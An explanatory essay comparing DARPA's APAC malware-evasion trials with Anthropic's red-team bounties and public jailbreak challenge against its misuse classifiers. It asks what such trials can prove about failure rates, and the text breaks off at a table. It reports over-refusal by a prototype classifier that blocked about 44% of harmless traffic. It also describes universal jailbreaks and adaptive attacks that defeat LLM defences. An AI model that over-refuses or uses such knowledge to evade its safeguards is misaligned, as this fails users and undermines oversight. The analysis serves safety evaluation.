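# Whether red-team evasion trials bound a detector's failure rate: DARPA's malware trials and AI misuse classifiers

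## What a detector's failure rate is, and what it means to bound it

A detector is a tool, or a tool together with the person who reads its output, that labels items harmful or harmless. App stores use detectors to keep malicious software (malware) away from their customers, and AI companies use them to stop people from getting dangerous instructions out of a chatbot. A detector can let a harmful item through (a miss, or false negative) or block or flag a harmless one (a false alarm). The failure rate is the share of harmful items that the detector misses, so it is defined only for a specified set of harmful items.

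Organisations often test a detector by assigning a red team, a group of people or AI systems, to get harmful items past it. The British government's AI Safety Institute described red-teaming as having domain experts spend time with an AI model to test its capabilities and break its safeguards. When a red team rarely succeeds, the organisation would like to conclude that real attackers will rarely succeed either. It wants an upper bound on the detector's failure rate, meaning a value that the rate does not exceed, either with certainty or with stated confidence under stated assumptions.

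### An app store and a chatbot

From 2012 to 2015 the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called Automated Program Analysis for Cybersecurity (APAC), which paid for malware detection tools and for teams to write malware that would evade them. *Demonstrating the Absence of Malice in Commodity Software* (Fraser 2015), by the programme's manager, describes a setting in which outside developers submit mobile apps to the Department of Defense, and analysts have to find the apps with hidden malicious functions before they reach the department's store. The detector was the tool and the analyst together. In one design, the tool produced a simplified picture of an app for the analyst to judge. In another, the analyst worked out how the app might misuse its permissions, and the tool confirmed or contradicted each suspicion. In both designs the analyst made the final decision, using tool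 output that could miss malicious behaviour or wrongly indicate it.

DARPA did not expect a perfect detector, according to its call for proposals, quoted in *DARPA: Automated Program Analysis for Cybersecurity* (Gianchandani, 2011). The call traced the difficulty to a 1936 mathematical result that no tool can answer every question about every program correctly. Practical tools must therefore accept false alarms, accept misses, or limit themselves to fairly weak properties of the software. A tool that blocked every app would miss no malware, but it would also block every harmless app. Google Play, the official Android store, held over 1.5 million apps in June 2025, according to *DeepTrust* (2025). A detector that raised false alarms on 1% of 1.5 million harmless apps would block 15,000 of them.

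In AI, the corresponding detector is a misuse classifier, a model that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful content. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards, which include these classifiers, as technical measures to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described a pair of classifiers built at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. One reads the user's input. The other reads the answer as the chatbot produces it, estimates after each word fragment how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Both learn from examples generated from a written list of permitted and restricted content. A false alarm here is a refusal to answer a harmless question. In its announcement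 of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that a first prototype refused too many harmless questions and might not have been practical to deploy.

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give an answer its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works across many different harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues also require the strategy to work reliably on the vast majority of questions in a domain and to produce detailed, specific answers. They do so because a person without expertise who wants to carry out a long scientific process needs many correct answers in a row and cannot check them. Each harmful answer that a classifier lets through is a miss, but there can be several misses without anyone having found a universal jailbreak, so the failure rate per answer is different from the failure rate per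 strategy.

### Three quantities under one name

Let *m*(*x*) be the chance that a detector lets a harmful item *x* through. If a malware scanner always gives the same verdict on the same file, *m*(*x*) is either 0 or 1. An AI system's *m*(*x*) can also fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because a chatbot's answer to the same question varies between attempts. People use "failure rate" for at least three quantities that depend on *m*(*x*).

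The average miss rate is the mean of *m*(*x*) over a stated population of harmful items. A tester can estimate it by randomly sampling that population and counting the misses. It is the easiest of the three to measure but a poor guide to what happens under deliberate attack. The organisers of the Robust Android Malware Detection Competition observed that machine learning usually detects malware well, but slight, deliberate changes to a sample can get it past the detector. For AI systems, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats safety on plain harmful questions and resistance to jailbreaks as related but separate properties, since two systems with similar scores on plain questions may differ considerably in how easily someone can bypass their safeguards.

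The attacker's chance is the probability that a given attacker gets what they want past the detector within their attack budget. The budget covers time, money, number of attempts, information and skill. The information attackers have can differ greatly between malware vetting and AI misuse detection. Fraser noted that someone who submits software for vetting can only hope it evades an unknown set of analyses. A chatbot user sees at once whether an answer came back, and can try again.

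An attack success rate is the share of attempts in a given test that succeed by that test's own criterion, and it can change greatly with the number of responses generated per question. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticize a published comparison in which one jailbreaking method had a success rate of 89% and another 31% against the same model. The testers got the higher figure by generating 392 responses to each question and judging the most promising one, and the lower figure by generating a single response. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate estimates something definite only once the tester has stated the attacker's goals, the conditions of the attack and what counts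 as success. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly argues that harm rates change with the method of attack, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, even when the model stays the same.

The worst case is the largest value of *m*(*x*) among all the harmful items that an attacker could submit. For a scanner with fixed verdicts, it is 100% if even one harmful app can evade the scanner, and zero otherwise. Nearly the same is true of a chatbot that an attacker can query without limit, because an attack with any fixed chance of success above zero will almost certainly succeed after enough independent retries. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) distinguished average from worst-case risk for machine-learning models in general. They point out that a model with a low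 average error may still perform arbitrarily badly on any particular input, which matters wherever a single catastrophic failure is unacceptable. They also explain that a naive calculation of the worst case would require searching every possible input, which is why nobody simply measures it.

The worst case can stay the same while an attacker's chance of success changes a great deal. Computer Weekly reported that the AI Security Institute found some kind of bypass in every system it tested. Over several generations of models, however, the time its red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. That difference would matter to an attacker with only half an hour, and to a developer deciding how closely to monitor users.

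### A worked example

Suppose a detector is run on a population of one million harmful items. It catches 999,000 and misses 1,000, or 1 in 1,000. All the missed items belong to one rare kind, which the detector never catches.

A tester who draws items at random will correctly measure an average miss rate of about 0.1%, but the worst-case miss rate, for items of the rare kind, is 100%. An attacker's chance of success depends on how they search. If one attacker in five would find the rare kind within a week, an attacker with a week to spend has a 20% chance of success, and once they find it, every further item of that kind gets through.

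The 0.1% figure means that items the detector always misses make up no more than 0.1% of this particular population. It doesn't limit how quickly someone looking for those items will find one. At that rate, an attacker who submitted items drawn at random would need 1,000 tries for a 63% chance of hitting at least one, but someone who understood how the detector works might need ten.

The average miss rate can also change while the detector stays the same. If the first successful attacker tells others, and a month later a tenth of all harmful submissions are of the rare kind, the average rises from 0.1% to 10%. Kaur states more generally that failures may lie in a region that the test almost never samples but that makes up nearly all of what the detector meets in use. A test that finds no failures therefore puts no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment without an assumption linking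 the test population to the deployed one. An upper bound on the worst case would be far more useful, because it would hold for the average over every population of the items it covers, but it is also the hardest to obtain.

### What a search can prove

A red teamer who gets a harmful item through has proved that a failure exists, and the worst case is at least as bad as the worst failure found. In the invented example, a single item of the rare kind shows that the worst case is 100%. If a system's behaviour varies, one success shows that *m*(*x*) is above zero for that input, and repeating the input helps estimate its value. Chouldechova and colleagues note that much red teaming serves as this sort of "existence proof" and doesn't need a rate.

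An unsuccessful search has no such direct consequence. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. A system with no known weakness may still have one that nobody has found. Herley mentions using a six-character, lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. The password may have withstood attacks, or nobody may have tried to guess it.

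Herley argues that a claim about the open-ended future, such as "Someone will break into this account", can be confirmed but never refuted. Naming a period makes the claim testable, and Herley accepts that one can observe whether a system meets a defined set of security goals. But a real attacker may do something the definition doesn't cover, so the bad outcome may happen even if the system meets every goal. The central difficulty with bounding a detector's failures seems to be that tests can only settle narrower claims than the ones people want to rely on.

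Experiments give some idea of how large the gap can be. Uesato and colleagues tried a stronger attack on several published defences for image classifiers, all of which had done reasonably well against the attacks their inventors chose. Two of the defences had kept 75% accuracy in the original style of testing, but under the stronger attack one fell below 10% and the other to zero. The stronger attack did not establish a sizeable gap for a third defence, which trained the classifier on attacked images and had scored 47%. Uesato and colleagues stress that any attack gives only a lower bound on the true risk. Treating the original error rates as upper bounds would have understated the true rates by up to 75 percentage points.

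A failed search sets a ceiling on a detector's failure rate only if we know or assume something about how the search was done. If testers draw items at random from a specified population, standard statistics gives a ceiling on the average miss rate for that population, with a stated level of confidence. An exhaustive search would establish the worst case over whatever it covered. So would a mathematical proof, though Herley points out that security proofs also begin from assumptions about what an attacker can do. A human red team neither samples at random nor searches exhaustively, so its failure to find a weakness sets a ceiling only if there is reason to believe the team would probably have found one that existed.

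That belief is harder to defend when the attackers in the test did not adapt. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes approach based on the results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-tested 12 well-known defences for language models with adaptive attacks and reached success rates above 90% in most cases, where the original papers had reported rates near zero. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted. Every figure in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) comes from an adversary who knows the defence, and the study flags the one defence for which its budget did not allow an adaptive test. Results from this kind of testing lie closer to the worst case, but they are still lower bounds on the worst-case failure rate, because a more skilled or more patient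 attacker might do better.

DARPA's programme and the AI developers thus face the same question. A red team with limited time, particular rules and a certain level of skill attacks a detector and counts the misses, which may be zero. Does that count set an upper bound on the average miss rate in real use, on a real attacker's chance of success or on the worst case? What would have to be true of the red team and its search for the bound to hold?

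## How DARPA's malware-evasion trials were run and what they found

DARPA's call for proposals set two goals for APAC in August 2011, Gianchandani reported. The primary goal was to build practical tools that could answer some useful security questions about some programs, and the secondary goal was to find the limits of what such imperfect tools can establish. DARPA expected to make about ten awards totaling $44.5 million, and limited the work to keeping malicious Java code out of the Defense Department's app stores for Android phones. Neither goal required anyone to show that a detector's failure rate stayed below a particular figure, so DARPA did not design the trials to provide such a bound.

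One challenge was turning an aim such as "not malicious" into properties that a tool can check. Fraser, the programme's manager, gave the example of a security project from 1987 to 1992 in which formal mathematical methods, applied mostly by hand, uncovered only 68% of the security flaws found. Such methods are useful only to the extent that the modelled properties cover everything that matters about the system.

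Fraser also explained that a research programme needed attackers because researchers could otherwise pick narrow classes of apps and malware that their tool already handled, get perfect results, and publish a paper with no apparent weak points. A slide summarized the objection: "The adversary doesn't care about your carefully-worded definition of the problem." Michael Gordon, who led MIT's team, told DARPA in April 2014 that the trials had forced MIT to make its tool more precise than publication required.

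The attackers also told the organisers what they had hidden and where, so the organisers could count what each detector missed. Nobody can do that with apps from a public store, where a malicious app that every detector misses looks just like a harmless one.

### How an engagement worked

APAC held six rounds of trials, which it called engagements, between November 2012 and October 2015. Seven research teams built detection tools at the start: BAE Systems, Iowa State University, MIT, Stanford, the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), the University of Utah and the University of Washington. The red teams, officially the Adversarial Challenge teams, were companies that wrote malicious Android apps. In most of the earlier trials, a control team analysed the same apps with existing tools. The company Five Directions designed the later trials, scored the results and described all six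 trials in *Automated Program Analysis for Cybersecurity (APAC)* (2016).

Early in each engagement, the research teams gave Five Directions a snapshot of their tools, which Five Directions passed to the red teams. While writing their apps, the red teams could run each tool on a draft to see whether it revealed the hidden malicious behaviour. They were adaptive attackers to that extent, but the research teams kept improving the tools after the snapshot, and the red teams could not rehearse against the analysts who would read the output. The red teams did get some idea of how the analysts worked in Engagement 2, when they and Five Directions analysed a set of apps with each research team.

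The red teams then delivered their finished apps, and from Engagement 2 onwards Five Directions checked each one against a list of acceptance criteria:

- All code had to be in Java, which ruled out native code, the kind compiled to run directly on the phone's processor.
- The code had to be readable, with no obfuscation (deliberate scrambling to make code hard to follow).
- The app had to have at least 1,000 lines of code and include the source code of any outside libraries.
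- It had to compile with agreed tools and run on a simulated phone or, from Engagement 4, on a real one.
- The malice had to be verifiable, and the red team had to supply instructions for triggering it.

Five Directions sent back any app that failed. It also told the research teams in advance which standard Android functions the apps would use, so they could prepare their tools.

These criteria avoided a lot of wasted effort. In the first engagement, some research teams could not analyse apps built with software that their tools did not support. However, the criteria also removed options that a malware author outside the programme would have. The ban on obfuscation had already affected the first trial, when Raytheon BBN, one of the red teams, used software to disguise the open-source projects its apps were based on. Some research teams complained that this was too close to obfuscation, and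 the organisers released clean versions of the apps during the trial. The APAC miss counts therefore apply to readable Java programs, analysed with the source code available.

Next, Five Directions divided the apps among the experiments in that engagement, trying to give each a similar mix of attack types, app sizes and attacks aimed at particular tools. This made the experiments more comparable, but it was not random sampling from any wider population of malware.

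For every app, each team filled in a form stating whether the app was malicious and, if so, where the malicious code was, what triggered it and what it did. A team that found no evidence of malice had to answer "no". From Experiment 2B onwards, teams could also use a question-and-answer service called the Oracle during the trial to check whether they had found the malice the red team had planted.

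In the take-home experiments, teams had between one working week and five weeks to analyse the apps in their own laboratories, with as many analysts as they wanted, and reported their own hours. In the on-site experiments, Five Directions could count the analysts and time them. For the on-site Experiment 1C, Iowa State reported an average of about 0.8 hours per app, while Five Directions calculated 3.5 person-hours from the number of people in the room and the time they took. Part of the difference was time spent writing up results, but Five Directions did not think this explained all of it.

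The organisers also had trouble separating the tools' contribution from the analysts'. After the first experiment, many teams either did not report whether their tool had helped or answered vaguely. Five Directions redesigned the form to ask about this more prominently, but still suspected that teams were overstating their tools' contribution. The results therefore describe a tool as used by a particular group of analysts. Fraser acknowledged in slides that the engagements did not account for analyst skill, and used Utah's hours in Experiment 5A to show that more experienced analysts were much faster.

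### From simple malware to complete detection

The first engagement used fairly simple malware, because the tools were still at an early stage. The research teams analysed 26 apps in the first experiment, 16 in the second and 10 in the third. Running three experiments left them too little time for research, so later engagements had one or two each. In Engagement 2 the red teams made their apps harder to analyse, and the research teams became slower and less accurate.

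The format had largely settled by Engagement 3. The table gives Five Directions' results from then on, as the number of apps each team analysed correctly.

| Experiment | Apps | Teams | Time allowed | Research teams' correct results | Control team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3A, March 2014 | 10, including 2 built as harmless | 6 research, 1 control | 5 days, take-home | MIT and Utah 9; Iowa State, Stanford and UCSB 6 or 7; Washington 3 | 1 |
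| 3B, April 2014 | 4, including 1 harmless | 6 research, 1 control | About 5 hours on site, 3 analysts per team | MIT 3; Washington 2; Iowa State, Stanford, UCSB and Utah 1 | 1 |
| 4A, September–October 2014 | 14, all malicious | 6 research, 1 control | 2 weeks, take-home | MIT and UCSB 14; Iowa State and Utah 13; Washington 11; Stanford 9 or 10 | 1 |
| 5A, March–April 2015 | 12, all malicious | 5 research | 2 weeks, take-home | MIT, UCSB and Utah 12; Stanford 9; Washington 8 | None |
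| 5B, April 2015 | 3, all malicious | 5 research | 6.5 hours on site, up to 5 analysts per team | MIT, Stanford, UCSB and Washington 3; Utah 2 | None |
| 6A, September–October 2015 | 8, all malicious | 5 research | 1 week, take-home | MIT, UCSB and Utah 8; Stanford 6; Washington 1 | None |
| 6B, October 2015 | 4, all malicious | 5 research | 6.5 hours on site, 3 or 4 analysts per team | MIT and Stanford 4; UCSB 3; Utah 2; Washington 1 | None |

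(Stanford's range for 4A follows from Five Directions' comparisons with its scores in 3A and 5A.)

In 3A, no team found the malice in an app called Entomologist. MIT and Utah, which used different tools and analysts, each got nine of the ten apps right, so Entomologist must have been the one both missed. An app store that ran every team's detector and rejected any app that at least one of them caught would still have accepted Entomologist.

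The worst results came from 3B, seven weeks later. Each team had three analysts and about five hours to examine four apps, three of them malicious. MIT correctly diagnosed two of the three malicious apps. Slides by Gordon, Kim and colleagues for *Information-Flow Analysis of Android Applications in DroidSafe*, a 2015 conference paper about MIT's tool, say the other six teams found an average of 0.17 malicious apps, or one in total. Five Directions' figures imply they found two. Every team except the control team correctly classified the harmless app, so Washington's second correct answer and the control team's only one must have been for malicious apps. By Five Directions' figures, the seven teams missed 17 of their 21 chances to catch a malicious app.

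Five Directions concluded that the malware had become too hard for the teams to analyse in an on-site session. APAC dropped on-site trials for the next engagement and brought them back in 5B with three apps instead of four, a longer session, and up to five analysts per team. This gave a full team up to 10.8 person-hours per app, compared with 3.8 in 3B. Two of the apps had been set aside from 5A, and the third was an unused one from an earlier engagement, so at least one red team had written its app against older versions of the tools. Four of the five teams got everything right.

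The extra time and the older app make it hard to tell how much of the improvement from 3B to 5B came from better tools. Five Directions called the adjustments effective because they produced more useful results. That makes sense for an organiser who wants to compare teams, since it is hard to identify the best tool when almost everyone fails. But when the organisers set the difficulty partly in response to earlier scores, the average score over several trials depends on their choices as well as on the detectors.

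From 4A onwards, MIT correctly analysed every malicious app, 41 in a row: 14 in 4A, 12 in 5A, 3 in 5B, 8 in 6A and 4 in 6B. This is the most impressive result in APAC and the obvious starting point for setting a low upper bound on a detector's failure rate.

The other teams' results show that the later apps were not simply easy. The five teams that took part in 5A, 5B, 6A and 6B all faced the same 27 malicious apps. MIT missed none of them, UCSB 1, Utah 3, Stanford 5 and Washington 14, for a total of 23 misses in 135 attempts, or 17%. Given this spread, each count describes only one tool and its analysts. MIT's result is also the best of five, so it might overstate the team's ability at least a little.

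The apps may also have been less varied than their number suggests. Several companies had written apps in the early engagements, but Fraser's slides from May 2015 name only Raytheon BBN as the programme's red team. If BBN was still the only red team in the autumn, it wrote all 12 apps in Engagement 6.

### How the trials differed from vetting an app store

Every app from 4A onwards was malicious, so these experiments could measure misses but not how often a team would have flagged a harmless app as malicious. In 4A the teams knew each app had something to find, and this changed how long they searched. Utah spent 152 hours on one app and 114 on another. Most apps took the teams between five and fifteen hours on average, and the two easiest took about three.

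An analyst at a real app store would not know that an app was malicious and could hardly spend 152 hours on it. Five Directions raised a related problem after 3A, where an app built to be harmless took the second-longest to analyse. An analyst can stop after finding malice, but otherwise has no clear stopping point. Five Directions expected that average analysis times could be much higher in a real store, where most apps would probably be harmless. A store that could not spend that long on each app would have to stop searching sooner, and would presumably miss more malicious apps.

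After three years, Fraser reported that analysts using APAC tools could each vet about one app per day with at least 80% accuracy. At that rate, a store receiving 100 apps a day would need about 100 analysts, and they might still misjudge up to 20 of the apps.

Speed varied as much as accuracy. UCSB, which like MIT made no mistakes in 5A or 6A, worked more than twice as fast as its nearest competitor in both. In 5B, Stanford needed only two hours and forty minutes for all three apps. *DroidSafe* (2016), MIT's final report to the Air Force, claims the highest accuracy and the highest throughput of human analysis in the last six experiments. The throughput claim is consistent with UCSB's lead only if it excludes the running time of MIT's software, which in 6A was longer than the time MIT's analysts spent.

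### Why the control team did so badly

The control team was supposed to show what competent analysts could do without the new tools. At first it provided a reasonable comparison. In 1C it detected 60% of the malware, more than four of the seven research teams once Five Directions took into account whether those teams' tools had helped, but it was slow, at 9.3 person-hours per app. In 2A it got only 5 of 16 apps right, partly because its analysts stopped when they found minor bugs and never reached the planted malware. In 2B it was as accurate as the best research team.

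Its results then fell sharply, to one app right out of ten in 3A, one out of four in 3B and one out of fourteen in 4A. When Five Directions asked for an explanation after 3A, the team said that the apps had become harder and that only two of its analysts had returned from the previous experiments, because others had left their school. It also said that the trial took place at the end of the academic quarter, when the students were finishing projects and preparing for exams, and that it had sent no questions to the Oracle because it had trouble finding anything that looked malicious. In 4A the team handed in results for only seven of the fourteen apps and did not reply when Five Directions asked about the rest.

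Some of the gap in 4A between MIT's fourteen and the control team's one therefore came from the difference between a funded team of specialists and a group of students who did half the work, rather than from MIT's tool. Five Directions warned that comparing the research teams with the control team would be difficult unless the control team's results became reliable. APAC ran Engagements 5 and 6 without a control team, so those trials have no measure of how hard the apps would have been for analysts using ordinary tools.

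### What three research teams counted

Iowa State, Washington and MIT each published results from the red teams' apps. Iowa State counted its analysts' verdicts, Washington counted the malicious apps its tool could detect, and MIT counted the individual data leaks its tool reported.

*Security Toolbox for Detecting Novel and Sophisticated Android Malware* (Holland, Deering and colleagues, 2015) describes Iowa State's approach, which kept a human in charge of the search. The software turns an app into a graph of its structure, control flow and data flow. It runs automatic checks and shows anything suspicious to an analyst, who forms a hypothesis about what the app might be doing and queries the graph to test it. When the team found a new type of malware, it wrote a new automatic check, so the detector changed during the trials.

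By the end of APAC's first phase, the Iowa State team had examined 77 apps, of which 62 were malicious. It classified 66 correctly, found only unintended malicious behaviour in 6, and missed the malware in 5. Holland and colleagues gave the misses as 6.5%, which is 5 out of all 77 apps. Only malicious apps can be missed, so the share of malicious apps missed was 5 out of 62, or 8.1%. That share would be higher if some of the 6 apps where the team found only unintended malicious behaviour also counted as misses.

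*Collaborative Verification of Information Flow for a High-Assurance App Store* (Ernst, Just and colleagues, 2014) describes Washington's tool. An app's developer declares which kinds of information the app may send to which destinations, and adds labels to the source code. The tool then checks that the code permits no other flows. For code that it can analyse, the absence of warnings is meant to guarantee that there are no undeclared flows. A human reviewer still has to judge whether the declared flows are reasonable, and to check the places where the developer has overridden a warning.

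The red teams came from five companies and had 20 people in total. Most were full-time security analysts, and they averaged more than two years of Android experience. They had the tool's source code, its documentation and the Washington team's own analysis of its weaknesses. The red teams produced 72 apps, 57 of them malicious, which reached Washington in five batches over eight months. They saw Washington's results for the first three batches and used them to make later malware harder to find.

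Of the 57 malicious apps, 47 involved improper flows of information. Ernst and colleagues reported that the tool detected 96% of these, or 45. The other ten did something else, such as draining the battery, and the tool was not built to catch them. The paper also gives an overall detection rate of 82%, but its own list marks only 45 of the 57 apps as detected, which is 79%. The 82% figure requires counting two more apps, which the list marks as ones a future version would catch. The team repeated the 82% in its final report, the University of Washington's *Static Program Analysis for Reliable, Trusted Apps* (2017). By the paper's own list, the tool missed 12 of the 57 malicious apps (21%), but only 2 of the 47 that involved improper information flows.

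Ernst and colleagues wrote that they extended the tool between batches in response to the red teams' apps, and that they used version 0.9.6 for the paper's experiments. This suggests that the 45 detections in the corrected figure are what the improved tool could find in apps that had helped to improve it, not what it caught when each batch first arrived. The paper also gives results for two batches in which people used the tool under time pressure. Washington's analysts correctly classified 80% of the apps in the third batch and 75% in the fifth, compared with 60% and 63% for the control team.

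Ernst and colleagues acknowledged that the tool might have become tuned to the kind of malware these five companies wrote, and that their own analysts might have been particularly skilled or lucky. They also noticed another limit: none of the red teams had hidden malicious behavior in one type of information flow that the tool leaves to human reviewers. They did not know whether this was too difficult for the red teams or had not occurred to them. The trials therefore provide no evidence about how often malware that uses this type of flow would get past the tool and its reviewers.

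The clearest result came from MIT's DroidSafe, which traces how sensitive data, such as a phone's location, could travel from where an app obtains it to where it could leave the app. Accurate tracing requires a detailed model of Android, and MIT's ran to about 1.3 million lines of code. Gordon and colleagues tested the tool on 24 real apps into which three red-team organisations had inserted leaks designed either to evade analysis tools or to swamp them with false alarms. DroidSafe reported all 69 malicious flows, while the best existing tool found 6.

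The comparison with the older tool is fair in the sense that both tools were tested on the same 24 apps. According to MIT, however, these were only the red-team apps with explicit leaks of sensitive data, the kind DroidSafe was designed to find. DroidSafe did not attempt to cover implicit leaks, in which an app reveals a secret through its behaviour without copying the data directly. Gordon and colleagues also ran it on a public collection of 94 small test apps that included implicit leaks. It found 94.3% of the flows there and missed only the implicit ones.

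The 69 detections were also not 69 separate tests, because the flows came from only 24 apps, and flows in the same app may well share code, an author and a method of concealment. The team also had these apps while it was still improving the tool. Before certain improvements, the tool used up 64 gigabytes of memory on 3 of the 24 apps without finishing.

Finally, DroidSafe reports harmless flows as well as malicious ones, since many apps have good reason to send data somewhere. An analyst has to decide which flows the user would not have agreed to. An app whose leak is reported can still get into the app store if the analyst mistakes the leak for a normal feature or runs out of time. In 3B, MIT's analysts worked with DroidSafe for five hours and still missed one malicious app in three.

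## How AI misuse classifiers are red-teamed and what the trials found

APAC's analysts could study an app for hours or days before deciding whether it was malicious. A misuse classifier has to decide while the user waits for an answer, and normally nobody checks its decision. Developers test a classifier by letting red teamers question a chatbot it guards and counting the answers it should have blocked.

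### Where the classifiers sit

A harmful request has to get past the input classifier, then the chatbot, which its developer has trained to decline such requests, and finally the output classifier. OpenAI also looks for misuse after the conversation. An attacker gets an answer only if all the live safeguards fail on the same exchange, so a trial of the complete system doesn't give a separate miss rate for the classifiers.

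Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer of protection helped, using a random tenth of the prompts from Anthropic's first red-team trial. A version of Claude with no training to refuse gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and ordinary Claude to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The 16% figure suggests that most of the prompts would not have worked even on an unprotected model, and including them lowers every percentage. As a share of the prompts that did work on the unprotected model, 0.5% becomes about 3%.

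In a typical human trial, participants get access to the guarded system, a list of forbidden questions, a rule for when an answer counts as harmful, a reward and a deadline. They usually try to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on the whole list. Another AI model usually judges whether an answer counts by comparing it with answers from a model without safeguards.

### The first bounty

Anthropic ran its first trial in 2024 through HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red teamers and newcomers. It estimated that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

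The participants had two months to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by a prototype of the classifiers, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic told them how the system was structured. An answer passed if its score for detail was at least half the average score of answers from an unguarded model. For most of the programme, participants could submit a set of answers, learn which had passed, and try once more. The reward rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per report, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

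Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000 hours" of red-teaming is the cautious end of an estimate by Sharma and colleagues. They used usage logs and participants' own reports to estimate 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warned that the self-reported hours might make the estimate too high.

The trial recorded many misses but no universal jailbreak, because none of the 113 reports contained passing answers to all ten questions. Nine reports had passing answers to more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

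Only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. If Anthropic had chosen ten questions as easy as that one, someone might well have answered them all.

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in how Anthropic had set up the system and did not count it against the classifiers. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a real attacker would still have benefited from the error, so the number of universal jailbreaks for the whole system could fairly be one instead of zero.

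The prototype also raised many false alarms. It would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot, and presumably nearly all of that traffic was harmless. Anthropic had built it mainly to be hard to break. The red-teamers who found no universal jailbreaks in thousands of hours were therefore testing a detector that few users would have tolerated.

### The automated test

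Anthropic then built classifiers that refused far less. It used a smaller model, expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and, for the main test, narrowed the forbidden subject to chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, these classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Part of the improvement over the earlier 44% came from the narrower subject. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the original, wider range of weapons, the false-alarm rate on real traffic was about 1.74%.

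To test the new classifiers, Anthropic automatically generated jailbreak prompts using known attacks and some designed to get past classifiers. Claude gave harmful answers to 86% of the prompts without the classifiers and to 4.4% with them. Anthropic's announcement says there were 10,000 prompts, but the paper reports the result for prompts held back from training and describes a held-back set of 5,681. A rate of 4.4% would mean about 440 successes out of 10,000 prompts, or 250 out of 5,681.

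The 4.4% figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.5%. Before this test, Sharma and colleagues removed prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from an unprotected model. They also used a less strict definition of success, which an answer met if it covered a quarter of the expected topics, including at least two harmful ones. Both choices would tend to raise the rate. But they also set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible in what was apparently the same collection of prompts, which would tend to lower it. The 4.4% is the attack success rate for one list of prompts, with no attacker able to adapt to the results. People who could study the classifiers' responses might do considerably better.

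### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration version of its classifier system to the public for a week and invited people to try to get past it. The system guarded a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. Participants had to get the model to answer one question at each of eight levels, and an automated grader told them whether an answer had passed. There was no prize at first, but on the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

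Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged borderline universal. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the other two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

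Four of 339 participants succeeded, or about 1.2%, but the denominator is doubtful. Anthropic's chart of the results shows 339 as the number of people who passed the first level. If Anthropic defined participants that way, the count excludes people who tried the first question and gave up.

It is tempting to conclude that the improved classifiers were easier to break than the prototype, since the two human trials involved roughly similar hours of work. However, Anthropic had changed several things at once:

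- **System:** The prototype covered four kinds of weapons and refused almost half of ordinary traffic. The demonstration covered only chemical weapons and, if it resembled the version in the automated test, refused very little harmless traffic.
- **Rules:** Participants in the first trial had two months, ten questions and one chance to resubmit after grading. In the second they had a week, eight questions and a grader they could use repeatedly.
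- **Participants:** Anthropic selected the first group from applicants, while anyone could join the second.

The looser thresholds probably made the second system easier to get past, and the grader certainly helped the attackers. We can't tell from the trials how much each mattered.

Anthropic argued that a real attack would be harder than the challenge, because a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out whether they were right, and because Anthropic could investigate suspicious users and update the classifiers, which it left unchanged during the challenge. Both points are fair, but a real attacker would also have more than seven days. All four successes came on the sixth and seventh days, so there would have been none if the challenge had stopped after five.

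### The next generation

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) opened another bounty, inviting selected researchers to attack an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for rewards of up to $25,000. It then moved them to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper led by Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei, reported results for four systems.

The first system had separate input and output classifiers, like those in the earlier trials. The second used an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the question that prompted it. The third saved money by having a small classifier screen everything and pass anything suspicious to a larger one. The fourth, which Anthropic called production-grade, replaced the small classifier with a probe, a calculation on the chatbot's internal activity that takes little compute.

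Participants again looked for one strategy that worked on eight questions about weapons. The paper counts a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got passing answers to more than five of the eight. In the table below, a universal jailbreak is a strategy that got passing answers to all eight.

| System | Model guarded | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty | Share of live traffic refused |
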